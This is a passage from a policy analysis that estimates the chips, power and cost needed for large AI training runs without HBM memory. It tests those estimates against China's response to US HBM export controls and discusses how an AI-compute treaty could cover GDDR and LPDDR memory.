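Researchers differ on whether to include attention when they count FLOP per token. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes it for a model with 8 billion parameters that trains on texts of 8,192 tokens. Multiplying by the parameters takes 45 billion FLOP per token, and attention takes another 13 billion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out, which makes little difference for Beam because attention was only about 2 percent of its total. Leaving it out for the 8-billion-parameter model would lower the reported utilization by more than a fifth.

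The analyst should also check that the estimated number of chips has enough memory to hold the model. All the hardware in the tables below passes this test for a trillion-parameter model, although the Cerebras wafers pass only because they keep the model in outside memory. Nvidia's Groq chips fall far short, so they are not in the tables.

### The H100 baseline

At 40 percent utilization, one H100 does

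989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.4×10^21 FLOP

in 100 days. The 10^24 run therefore needs about 293 H100s, and the 10^27 run about 293,000. At 1 kilowatt per chip, they would draw 0.29 MW and 290 MW. The earlier estimate of 234 H100s assumed 50 percent utilization, which few large runs seem to reach.

Even 40 percent is a good result for a training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 percent, and DeepSeek reached about 44. The Beam developers reached only 21 percent on Nvidia's B300 chips, and *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, gives an average of 21 percent and a peak of 31. A 40 percent baseline is therefore generous to the H100 and makes the penalty for other hardware look larger.

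The figure of 1 kilowatt per chip matches Koopmanschap and Barten, who equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, but it is probably too low. In its *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment when it has no data sheet for the server, then by 1.2 or 1.4 for cooling and other losses. For a 700-watt H100, that gives 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts. The estimates here use 1 kilowatt for the H100 and add the same 43 percent to the rated power of the other chips. Using Epoch AI's factors for all of them would raise the megawatts by half or more without changing the penalties.

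An H100 costs about $30,000. Scher and colleagues give almost the same price, about $500,000 for 16 in 2025. Server and network prices are harder to find, so the $3,000 per chip added for them is a guess. Buying the 293 chips with servers and networking would then cost $9.7 million. A 100-day run would use up $530,000 of the hardware's value and $70,000 of electricity, about $600,000 in total.

Renting would cost much more. On November 3, 2026, H100s rented for an average of $2.73 per hour on Akash's marketplace, which would put the run at $1.9 million. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 for a group of chips that includes the H100, which would put it at $1.1 million. Rents also cover the owner's building, idle time and profit, and they change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen by 40 percent.

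### Inputs for the other chips

| | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Utilization | Facility power per chip (kW) | Price per chip with server and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (HBM) | 989 | 40% | 1.0 | $33,000 |
| Rubin (HBM) | 4,000 | 20 to 40% | 2.5 | $86,000 |
| RTX 5090 (GDDR) | 210 | 20 to 60% | 0.82 | $8,000 |
| Crescent Island (LPDDR) | 200, assumed | 20 to 50% | 0.5 | Not announced |
| WSE-3 (SRAM) | 15,600 | 4 to 60% | 36 | $500,000 |

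Rubin is Nvidia's current HBM chip. Nvidia says that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of them, with a combined speed of 160 EFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4,000 TFLOP/s and 2.5 kW per chip. The utilization range runs from Beam's result on the previous generation to the H100 baseline. The price is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from an unnamed source quoted by 3DTested, who puts a rack of 72 Rubin chips at $5 million to $7 million. The table uses the middle of that range.

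For the RTX 5090, the upper utilization is close to the 59 percent that Luo and colleagues measured on 96 cards. The lower one comes from the earlier example of 32 cards splitting a single layer. A good team would avoid that split, so the true figure is probably in the upper half of the range. The price is based on $5,000 per card. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reports that the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200 in September 2026, about 2.5 times the list price. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* gives a similar figure.

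Intel hasn't published a speed for Crescent Island, so the table uses 200 TFLOP/s, the speed its expected memory bandwidth could support. The only direct measurement of training with this kind of memory seems to come from Schultheis and Alistarh, who tested Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 300 GB/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, it reached 44 percent utilization on a model with half a billion parameters and 63 percent on one with 7 billion. Their speeds imply a peak of about 117 TFLOP/s, which puts the machine's roofline corner near 390 FLOP per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. The Spark therefore achieved good utilization with less bandwidth per FLOP than an H100 has. But a single machine loses no time to communication with other machines, so the table lowers the upper utilization figure to 50 percent. The lower figure is the same as for the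 RTX 5090, because Crescent Island has the same PCIe links.

Cerebras has published no utilization figures for large training runs, so the range comes from the earlier estimates for weight streaming. The upper end is for an ordinary model and the lower end is for a mixture-of-experts model. Most projects would fall near one end or the other.

### Results

The table covers the run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. In each range, the first number goes with the highest utilization. The chips, megawatts, megawatt-hours and cost are 1,000 times higher for the 10^27 run.

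| | Chips | MW | MWh | Cost ($ million) | Penalty in chips | Penalty in energy | Penalty in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 293 | 0.29 | 700 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rubin | 72 to 145 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 430 to 870 | 0.38 to 0.77 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| RTX 5090 | 920 to 2,760 | 0.76 to 2.3 | 1,800 to 5,400 | 0.59 to 1.8 | 3.1 to 9.4 | 2.6 to 7.7 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| Crescent Island | 1,160 to 2,890 | 0.58 to 1.4 | 1,400 to 3,500 | Unknown | 4.0 to 9.9 | 2.0 to 4.9 | Unknown |
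| WSE-3 | 12 to 185 | 0.45 to 6.7 | 1,100 to 16,000 | 0.45 to 6.7 | 0.04 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 23 | 0.7 to 11 |

Counting the extra chips is useful only for comparing chips of similar size, since one wafer-sized chip costs as much as 15 H100s. Energy and cost are fairer ways to compare different designs.

The RTX 5090's penalty comes mostly from the card's slow arithmetic and little from its GDDR memory. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same memory but is faster. At the August 2026 rents that Luo and colleagues collected, a run would cost $2.6 million on RTX PRO 6000s, compared with $2.8 million on H200s.

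Crescent Island has no price. By these formulas, each card would have to cost less than about $7,300, including its share of the server and network, to match the H100 baseline at 50 percent utilization. At 20 percent, it would have to cost less than $1,600, which is about half of what the calculation allows for the server and network alone.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from RTX 5090s at 40 percent utilization. That baseline gives penalties of 4.7 in chips, 3.9 in energy and 1.5 in cost. Facility power ranges from just above the card's own 575 watts to the figure from Epoch AI's method.

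| Input | Range | Penalty in chips | Penalty in energy | Penalty in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 utilization | 60% to 20% | 3.1 to 9.4 | 2.6 to 7.7 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| H100 utilization | 20% to 50% | 2.4 to 5.9 | 1.9 to 4.8 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Price of an RTX 5090 | $2,000 to $7,000 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Facility power per RTX 5090 | 0.7 to 1.4 kW | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

Utilization matters most because it affects all three penalties, while price affects only cost and power mainly affects energy. The H100's utilization matters almost as much as the gaming card's. If large HBM clusters usually run at Beam's 21 percent and gaming clusters could reach 40 percent, most of the penalty would disappear. But an inexperienced team would probably do worse than its competitors on either kind of hardware, so analysts shouldn't compare a badly run HBM cluster with a well-run gaming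 cluster.

The most useful measurement would be the speed of pretraining a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 500 RTX 5090s, the fewest that can hold one copy. The test needs only a few hundred steps. Someone would have to assemble about $4 million of hardware, but running it for a day would cost only about $3,700 at the hourly rate that Luo and colleagues calculate. Testers should measure tokens per second rather than rely on the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), utilization can stay high while a chip waits for memory, even as the share of peak FLOP/s falls.

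Intel could remove most of the uncertainty in the LPDDR estimate by publishing Crescent Island's peak speed and price. The number missing from the wafer estimate is the utilization of a CS-3 cluster training a mixture-of-experts model.

Using 4-bit arithmetic could also reduce the number of cards needed. The RTX 5090 does 1,676 TFLOP/s in 4 bits, a format the H100 doesn't support. Luo and colleagues did 72 percent of the arithmetic for Puro-2B in 8 bits and the rest in 16. If a project could do that 72 percent in 4 bits, the RTX 5090's average peak would be about 570 TFLOP/s, compared with about 1,550 for an H100 using 8 bits. The project would then need 2.7 cards per H100 instead of 4.7. This would help only if the model learned just as well in 4 bits. The newest HBM chips also support 4-bit training.

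### Comparison with published estimates

The Puro-2B run can be used to check the formulas. They put the ownership cost of an RTX 5090 at $0.26 per hour, while Luo and colleagues report $0.31. Scaling up the run's cost of $6,900 gives about $410,000 for 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the $590,000 in the results table. The scaled figure is lower because the run used 8-bit arithmetic, which raised the cards' average peak from 210 to 327 TFLOP/s. An H100 gains as much from 8-bit arithmetic, so the penalty stays the same. The $6,900 leaves out failed runs, data preparation, evaluation and staff, which a secret project would also have to pay for.

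Gaming cards did much better in tests of RoundPipe by a different group. Luo and colleagues paid $2.32 per hour for a server with eight RTX 4090s and $8.16 for one with eight A800s. Since the gaming cards reached at least 76 percent of the A800s' speed, they processed about 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar. In the results table, gaming cards at best break even with H100s. Most of the gap arises because the RoundPipe comparison uses rents and the table uses ownership costs. An H100 rents for about three times the ownership cost given by the formulas, whereas the rent Luo and colleagues paid for gaming cards is close to the formulas' figure. RoundPipe's results also come from a single server, so they include no delays from traffic between servers.

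Epoch AI calculated that 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which use HBM, could do 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days while drawing 10 gigawatts. Scaling this down to 10^27 FLOP gives 200 MW, near the low end of the 180 to 360 MW that the formulas give for Rubin. This agreement gives some support to the HBM figures but doesn't test the figures for chips without HBM. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for 10^27 FLOP on gaming cards.

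The slowdowns that Tithi and colleagues simulated for much slower HBM are about as large as the RTX 5090's penalty in chips. But the simulated slowdowns come from memory speed alone, while the card's penalty comes from slow arithmetic and slow links.

### What the penalty means for the smaller run

For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the penalty hardly matters. Even at 20 percent utilization, a government could do the run with 2,760 RTX 5090s that cost $22 million and draw 2.3 MW. An H100 cluster would cost about $10 million, and the extra $12 million wouldn't deter a state or a large company. Many smaller companies could raise it too.

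The cluster's power use wouldn't reveal it to satellites either, since they may miss sites below about 10 MW. The cluster would draw 10 MW only if the energy penalty reached 34, and even the wafers at 4 percent utilization stay below that penalty.

### What the penalty means for the larger run

At 10^27 FLOP, with the same penalties, the government would need 0.9 to 2.8 million RTX 5090s, drawing 0.76 to 2.3 gigawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI describes a 1.6-gigawatt aluminum smelter in Bahrain as one of the most power-hungry facilities in the world. It also notes that US utilities take more than 55 months to process requests for grid connections of 200 MW or more. An H100 cluster would also need a connection of at least 200 MW, but the gaming cards would need 2.6 to 7.7 times as much power.

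Buildings become a large expense at this scale. Epoch AI estimates that buildings, land and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or roughly $9.5 billion per gigawatt of total power. Gaming cards need so much power that their buildings would cost about as much as the cards.

| | Hardware | Buildings and utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293,000 H100s | $9.7 billion | $2.8 billion | $12 billion |
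| 920,000 RTX 5090s | $7.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $15 billion |
| 2.76 million RTX 5090s | $22 billion | $22 billion | $44 billion |

A rich state could pay $15 billion, and perhaps even $44 billion. Getting the cards may be harder than paying for them. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35 percent in three months that year, and an order for a million more would push them up further. A small state or an ordinary company probably couldn't get enough power or cards for the run, although most of them couldn't manage the H100 version either.

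The wafer figures are less useful at this scale, because multiplying them by 1,000 gives 12,000 to 185,000 wafers, far more than weight streaming could keep in use.

### Common errors

Comparing chips' peak speeds in different number formats can change a penalty several times over. Rubin does 17,500 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 18 times the H100's 16-bit speed. In matching formats, Rubin is 4 times as fast in 16 bits and 9 times as fast in 8 bits. Utilization also depends on which format's peak is used. Epoch AI's scenario assumes 30 percent utilization of a GB200 speed of about 5,400 TFLOP/s. That speed is more than twice the 16-bit peak of 2,500, so the 30 percent equals about 65 percent of the 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* notes that dividing 4-bit work by a 16-bit peak can give a utilization above 100 percent.

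Shop prices are a poor guide to what a state would pay. A state that buys directly from card makers might pay close to the list price, and one that makes its own chips would pay only the production cost. At $2,000 per card, the cost penalty at 40 percent utilization falls from 1.5 to 1.1. But if export controls forced a state to buy from smugglers, it might pay more than the shop price. Averages for groups of chips can be even more misleading. Sarı's median of $5.45 per hour is for a group that includes the RTX 5090 and Nvidia's B200 and B300, and it is almost 18 times the hourly cost that Luo and colleagues calculate for owning an RTX 5090.

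Analysts also tend to leave out failures. The Beam developers reached 21 percent utilization while training ran steadily, but averaged 18 percent because the system was slow after each restart. Making up for that loss alone takes 17 percent more chips. The results table leaves out such losses and the spare cards that a large gaming cluster would need.

Utilization figures from pretraining don't apply to later phases. EngGPT2's developers report utilization well under 10 percent in post-training, mostly because the model was generating text and synchronizing often. They did 3.6×10^20 FLOP of this work in 4,000 GPU-hours, or 25 TFLOP/s per chip. For reinforcement learning, an analyst should estimate generation separately, using memory bandwidth.

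## Testing the estimate against China's response to HBM controls

By the estimates above, a training run on RTX 5090s costs about one to three times as much as one on H100s and uses roughly three to eight times as much electricity. If these figures are right, developers who can't get any HBM should switch to other memory, while those who can still get some should mostly keep using it. The restrictions that the United States placed on HBM sales to China in December 2024 provide a rough test. Chinese companies have had two years to respond, with large budgets, skilled engineers and a government that wants them to use domestic chips.

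### Stockpiling before the rule

The US Commerce Department announced the restriction on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates. It puts Samsung's direct sales at 11.4 million stacks in total and adds another 1.6 million from other suppliers and routes. Buyers already knew a ban was coming. Dylan Patel says in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that the US government signaled it for nine months.

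The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, uses eight stacks, so the stacks that arrived in December 2024 were enough for 875,000 of them. Judging by Epoch AI's production totals, each 910C counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents. That month's stacks could therefore supply about 690,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the larger reference run needs.

### Memory as the limit on Huawei's output

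Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that Huawei was short of HBM but had plenty of logic dies. It had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, and China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, could make millions more. The group forecast that Huawei would build 805,000 Ascends in 2025. For 2026 they expected about 300,000 910Cs if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM, and over 5 million if it could get HBM for every die.

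Estimates like these are rough. For 2024, Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascends, most of them 910Bs, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* uses a reported figure of 200,000 910Bs.

A later analysis by Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, which matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. It divides them by the source of their memory:

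| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably LPDDR or something similar |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Even so, the table suggests that Huawei's output of chips with HBM hardly changed, going from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026. All the growth in Huawei's total chip output came from the 950PR.

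### The Ascend 950PR

Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same computing die but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and is meant for processing prompts. The 950DT has up to 144 GB with 4 TB/s, and Huawei reserves it for work that depends more on bandwidth, such as generating text. Huawei started mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT was making a lot of LPDDR but very little HBM.

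It isn't certain that the 950PR lacks HBM. Li reports in *Huawei Ascend 950 to feature in-house HBM in 2026* that Huawei announced in September 2025 that the chip would use HBM of its own design. Epoch AI doubts this, partly because a picture said to be of the chip shows the memory too far from the computing dies for HBM. It also thinks the memory could be a custom design by CXMT. An inspector who relied on Huawei's description might classify the chip differently from one who opened the package.

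If Epoch AI is right, Huawei has responded to the shortage by making an HBM-free AI chip, the 950PR, in very large numbers. Huawei sells it for inference, but its specifications suggest it could also train models. The 950's computing die does 1,000 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so presumably about 500 in 16-bit. The 950PR's roofline corner would then be about 310 FLOP per byte, close to the H100's 295, so memory should limit both chips about equally often. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 580 of Huawei's chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 580,000, fewer than Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

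HBM might not speed up pretraining on this die much. In the Erlangen measurements, H100s with 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, or about 410 FLOP per byte, spent around 22 percent of their time on memory-bound work. If that time is proportional to a chip's FLOP per byte, a 950PR (about 310 FLOP per byte) would take about 12 percent longer than a 950DT (125) to pretrain the same model. The real gap is probably larger, because slower memory would also slow some of the matrix multiplications.

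Someone with both versions could measure the gap by pretraining the same model on each. That would come close to the missing experiment, in which only the memory speed changes.

### Chinese HBM

China's own HBM arrived slowly:

- In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei. Analysts put the company three to four years behind the leaders.
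- In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) blamed technical problems and pressure to use Chinese equipment for delays in CXMT's mass production. Another Chinese company, JHICC, was making the older HBM2E, but only on a small scale.
- In August, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E and planned to expand in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it.
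- In October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, although its yields were still far below SK hynix's 70 percent. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, adds that the HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

CXMT could make more HBM if it made less ordinary DRAM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers per month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect about 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Ordinary DRAM has been extremely profitable during the current shortage, so they think the Chinese government will have to push CXMT to make more HBM.

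Forecasts of how many AI chips Chinese HBM could supply in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. AI Frontiers expected enough HBM for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 chips is for Huawei alone and assumes that Huawei gets about three quarters of CXMT's HBM.

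Epoch AI expects Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, but it would be enough for three training runs of 10^27 FLOP at once. CXMT is not one of the three companies the memory check covers, so a treaty would also need inspectors in its factories.

### What Chinese developers trained on

In 2025, leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, trained mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Patel and colleagues. They also report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models in the United States on an American company's cloud. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

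Some of the Nvidia chips reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Chinese developers also rented chips abroad, which is legal. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60 percent to China's AI computing power.

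ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of China's total compute, one based on the supply of chips and one on demand from Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude. The demand-based estimate includes a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, that cluster could do about 4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a little under half the compute of the larger reference run.

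Legal imports of Nvidia's best chips had nearly stopped by 2026, this time because of China. Chinese customs officers were told to block the H200 after Washington cleared it for sale, and by April Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to AI Central. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) predicted that domestic chips would take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market that year.

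Training moved to Chinese chips more slowly than inference did. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote in June that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips to run models, but that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on them. The same month, a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a pretrained model and usually takes much less computing than pretraining.

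Larger projects followed late in the year. In November, Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reported that China Telecom had trained Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. By the H100-equivalent figure above, a cluster of that size could do 10^24 FLOP in about five days at 40 percent utilization. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next main model on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In December, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reported that ByteDance had finished pretraining its Seed-OSS models on "Chinese-made chips", a description that fits both the 910C, which has HBM, and the 950PR.

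Gaming cards played a very small part. The largest published run on them is still Puro-2B, which is far smaller than Xing4.1-Preview. No leading Chinese model is known to have been pretrained without HBM, although ByteDance's may be an exception. Outside China, the best example of a model pretrained without HBM is Jais 2, which Cerebras and its partners trained on SRAM-based wafers.

Some developers responded to the shortage by changing their software. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese company MiniMax, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on its new M4 model. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that his team redesigned the model so that only about 0.2 percent of the data enters the attention calculation. Yan said M4 had become 55 times as efficient in two months. This case fits Chatham House's warning that better software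 can weaken hardware controls.

### Evidence for a real penalty

Chinese companies have worked hard to get HBM. They bought years' worth of it before the ban, and according to Popa they have since paid several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks, Chinese officials asked the US to relax its limits on HBM but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further move to slower memory.

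The price gives a rough minimum for what HBM is worth to these buyers. Epoch AI assumes a normal price of $15 per GB, or about $1,900 for a chip with 128 GB. At four times that price, the memory would cost $7,700. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT sells for around $20,000, so companies that pay the extra $5,800 must expect HBM to make the chip roughly 30 percent more useful. They may expect far more than that, so the price is weak evidence of how large the penalty could be.

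Patel and colleagues argue that GDDR and LPDDR are unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning and for large-scale inference, both of which depend on fast text generation. Their argument does not rule out pretraining a model on slower memory and doing the reinforcement learning elsewhere.

### Evidence that the test was too easy

Chinese developers never ran out of HBM. They had the stockpile, along with smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and could almost always find another chip with HBM when their first choice was unavailable. They therefore had little reason to write training software for HBM-free hardware, even if the penalty for training without HBM is small.

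The lack of large HBM-free training runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because until late 2026 Chinese developers pretrained almost no leading models on domestic chips of any kind. DeepSeek's failed attempt used Ascends that had HBM. Epoch AI blames the Ascend software, which it says is difficult to work with and years behind Nvidia's. The 950PR had been in mass production for less than a year, so developers would have had little time to train a large model on it.

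Companies also compete to release models quickly and serve them cheaply, and they need the same chips for both. These goals matter less to a government breaking a treaty, which might accept three times the cost and a six-month delay to get a model it couldn't otherwise have.

I think HBM-free chips can't be just as good for everything, or buyers would not have paid so much extra for HBM. A twentyfold penalty for all AI work also seems unlikely, because Huawei probably would not have built 750,000 almost useless chips. The estimated penalties, roughly 3 to 10 times in chips and 1 to 3 times in cost, fit between those extremes, but so would many other figures. These companies' behavior is much stronger evidence about inference than about pretraining.

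### How export controls differ from a treaty

The US controls restricted HBM sales to certain countries, while factories elsewhere kept making it for other buyers. A treaty that tracked every HBM stack would cut off most of the smuggling and renting that kept Chinese developers supplied. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore have a stronger reason to use HBM-free chips than any Chinese company has had so far, so China's response to the controls probably understates how quickly that government would switch.

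Secrecy, however, would make training on unfamiliar hardware harder. Huawei advertises its chips and publishes much of their software, so customers can report problems and outside programmers can fix them. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips even with the company's engineers on site. A hidden project would have fewer people to ask for help, and its failures would be just as expensive.

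The stockpiling is more directly relevant to a treaty. Governments would probably negotiate for years, and everyone would know which components the agreement would cover. Chinese buyers collected 7 million stacks in a month, so a long negotiation could produce much larger stockpiles unless the parties declared their existing stocks or froze sales early. A government could also stockpile HBM-free chips during that time without anyone counting them.

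The controls also gave nobody the right to inspect Huawei's warehouses or CXMT's factories, and after two years of outside research, the highest estimate of the number of smuggled chips is still five times the lowest. Inspectors with access to factories and records should be able to count HBM much more accurately. But the 950PR shows how little they could learn from that count alone. Huawei made hundreds of thousands of these AI chips in a year, and outsiders still disagree about what kind of memory is in them.

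## Writing rules that cover GDDR, LPDDR and ordinary DRAM

If a treaty covered only HBM, inspectors would have to establish what memory the Ascend 950PR contains to decide whether to count it. Drafters can avoid this dispute by also writing rules for hardware without HBM, which can apply to memory chips, finished accelerators or clusters. A rule on memory chips would apply earliest in the supply chain, but it would burden almost every company that makes electronics. A rule on accelerators would mostly burden chip designers and their customers. A rule on clusters would burden only people who own a lot of computing power, but inspectors would have to know where the clusters are.

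### Why inspectors can't track ordinary memory

Production totals wouldn't reveal an illegal cluster even if it used HBM. At Epoch AI's normal price of $15 per GB, Bernstein's revenue estimates for Samsung and SK hynix imply about 1.1 billion GB of HBM in the third quarter of 2026, or 30 million stacks of 36 GB. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 293,000 H100s, which contain about 1.5 million stacks, roughly 1 percent of a year's output. Inspectors would have to track every stack. They could do this because the stacks go to a small number of packaging plants.

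Other kinds of DRAM go to far more buyers. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions their use in phones, laptops, game consoles, cars, mobile network equipment and medical devices. Memory makers usually publish revenue rather than gigabytes, so total output has to be estimated. About a billion phones a year with 8 GB each would use 8 exabytes. CSIS cites estimates that data centers will consume 50 to 70 percent of the memory chips made in 2026, which leaves at most half for phones. Total DRAM output should therefore be at least 16 exabytes a year. The table shows how much of that a cluster for the larger run would need.

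| Cluster for 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | Memory | Ordinary products with as much memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 to 2.8 million RTX 5090s | 29 to 88 petabytes of GDDR | 2 to 6 million PlayStation 5 consoles |
| 253,000 chips with Cadence's memory design | 146 petabytes of LPDDR | 12 million phones with 12 GB |
| 1.2 to 2.9 million Crescent Islands with 160 GB | 190 to 460 petabytes of LPDDR | 15 to 39 million phones with 12 GB |

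Even the largest figure is less than 3 percent of a year's DRAM. Finding that much memory would mean tracking billions of chips through phone factories, car suppliers and repair shops.

Drafters could also control ordinary memory by accident. Scher and colleagues define "advanced computer chips" as integrated circuits made on a 28-nanometer process or better. Leading DRAM processes are finer than that, so the definition arguably includes the memory in phones. Article VI of their draft would then require the treaty body to authorize and track every sale of that memory to a country outside the treaty. An explicit exception for memory other than HBM would fix this.

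### The 2026 memory shortage

Memory makers have little spare output to absorb the delays that tracking would cause. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have moved production to HBM, and CSIS describes the effects on buyers of other memory. Dell expected to raise computer prices by 15 to 20 percent, and the network equipment maker Ericsson reported higher costs for its base stations. DRAM makes up as much as 30 percent of the input costs of phones and laptops. Carmakers can't easily change suppliers, because qualifying a new part takes a long time. Micron's new factories in Idaho won't open before 2027, and Intel's chief executive expected no relief until 2028.

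All this happened without any restriction on ordinary DRAM. If drafters extended Article VI's halt on production at untracked factories to GDDR and LPDDR, a dispute over access to one factory could raise the price of phones worldwide. The extension would also be politically difficult. Nine industry associations have asked the US government to help increase the supply of memory, while the three makers warn that intervention could distort the market.

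A treaty that limited AI chips might well end the memory shortage, since memory makers would probably switch HBM production lines back to ordinary DRAM. That would help consumers, but it would also help a government buying GDDR or LPDDR for a secret cluster.

Requiring memory makers to report large purchases would be much less burdensome than tracking chips. Makers could name each customer that buys more than 5 petabytes of GDDR or LPDDR a year, enough for about 160,000 RTX 5090s or 420,000 phones with 12 GB. Most would be familiar phone, console and graphics card companies, but an unknown buyer of GDDR on that scale would warrant a visit. The rule would not catch the smaller run, whose 1,400 or so RTX 5090s contain only about 44 terabytes.

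### Numerical limits on accelerators

US export rules are the most developed example of limits on finished chips. They are meant to keep certain countries from getting advanced chips, so they don't need a way to find hidden ones, but a treaty could use the same measurements.

The first version, in October 2022, depended partly on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed its NVLink connection from 600 to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced those limits with simpler ones based on TPP and performance density:

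Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimeters

The H100 scores about 19. Performance density stops a company from replacing one large chip with several small, fast ones that each stay under the TPP limit. In the version of the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, a data-center chip is controlled if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
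- TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. This exempts many gaming cards, but not the RTX 5090. The rule uses the highest TPP a chip can reach in any number format, which for this card is 419 teraflops × 16 bits ≈ 6,700, based on its speed when it keeps running totals in 16-bit precision. Exporters may still be able to use a license exception for gaming cards.

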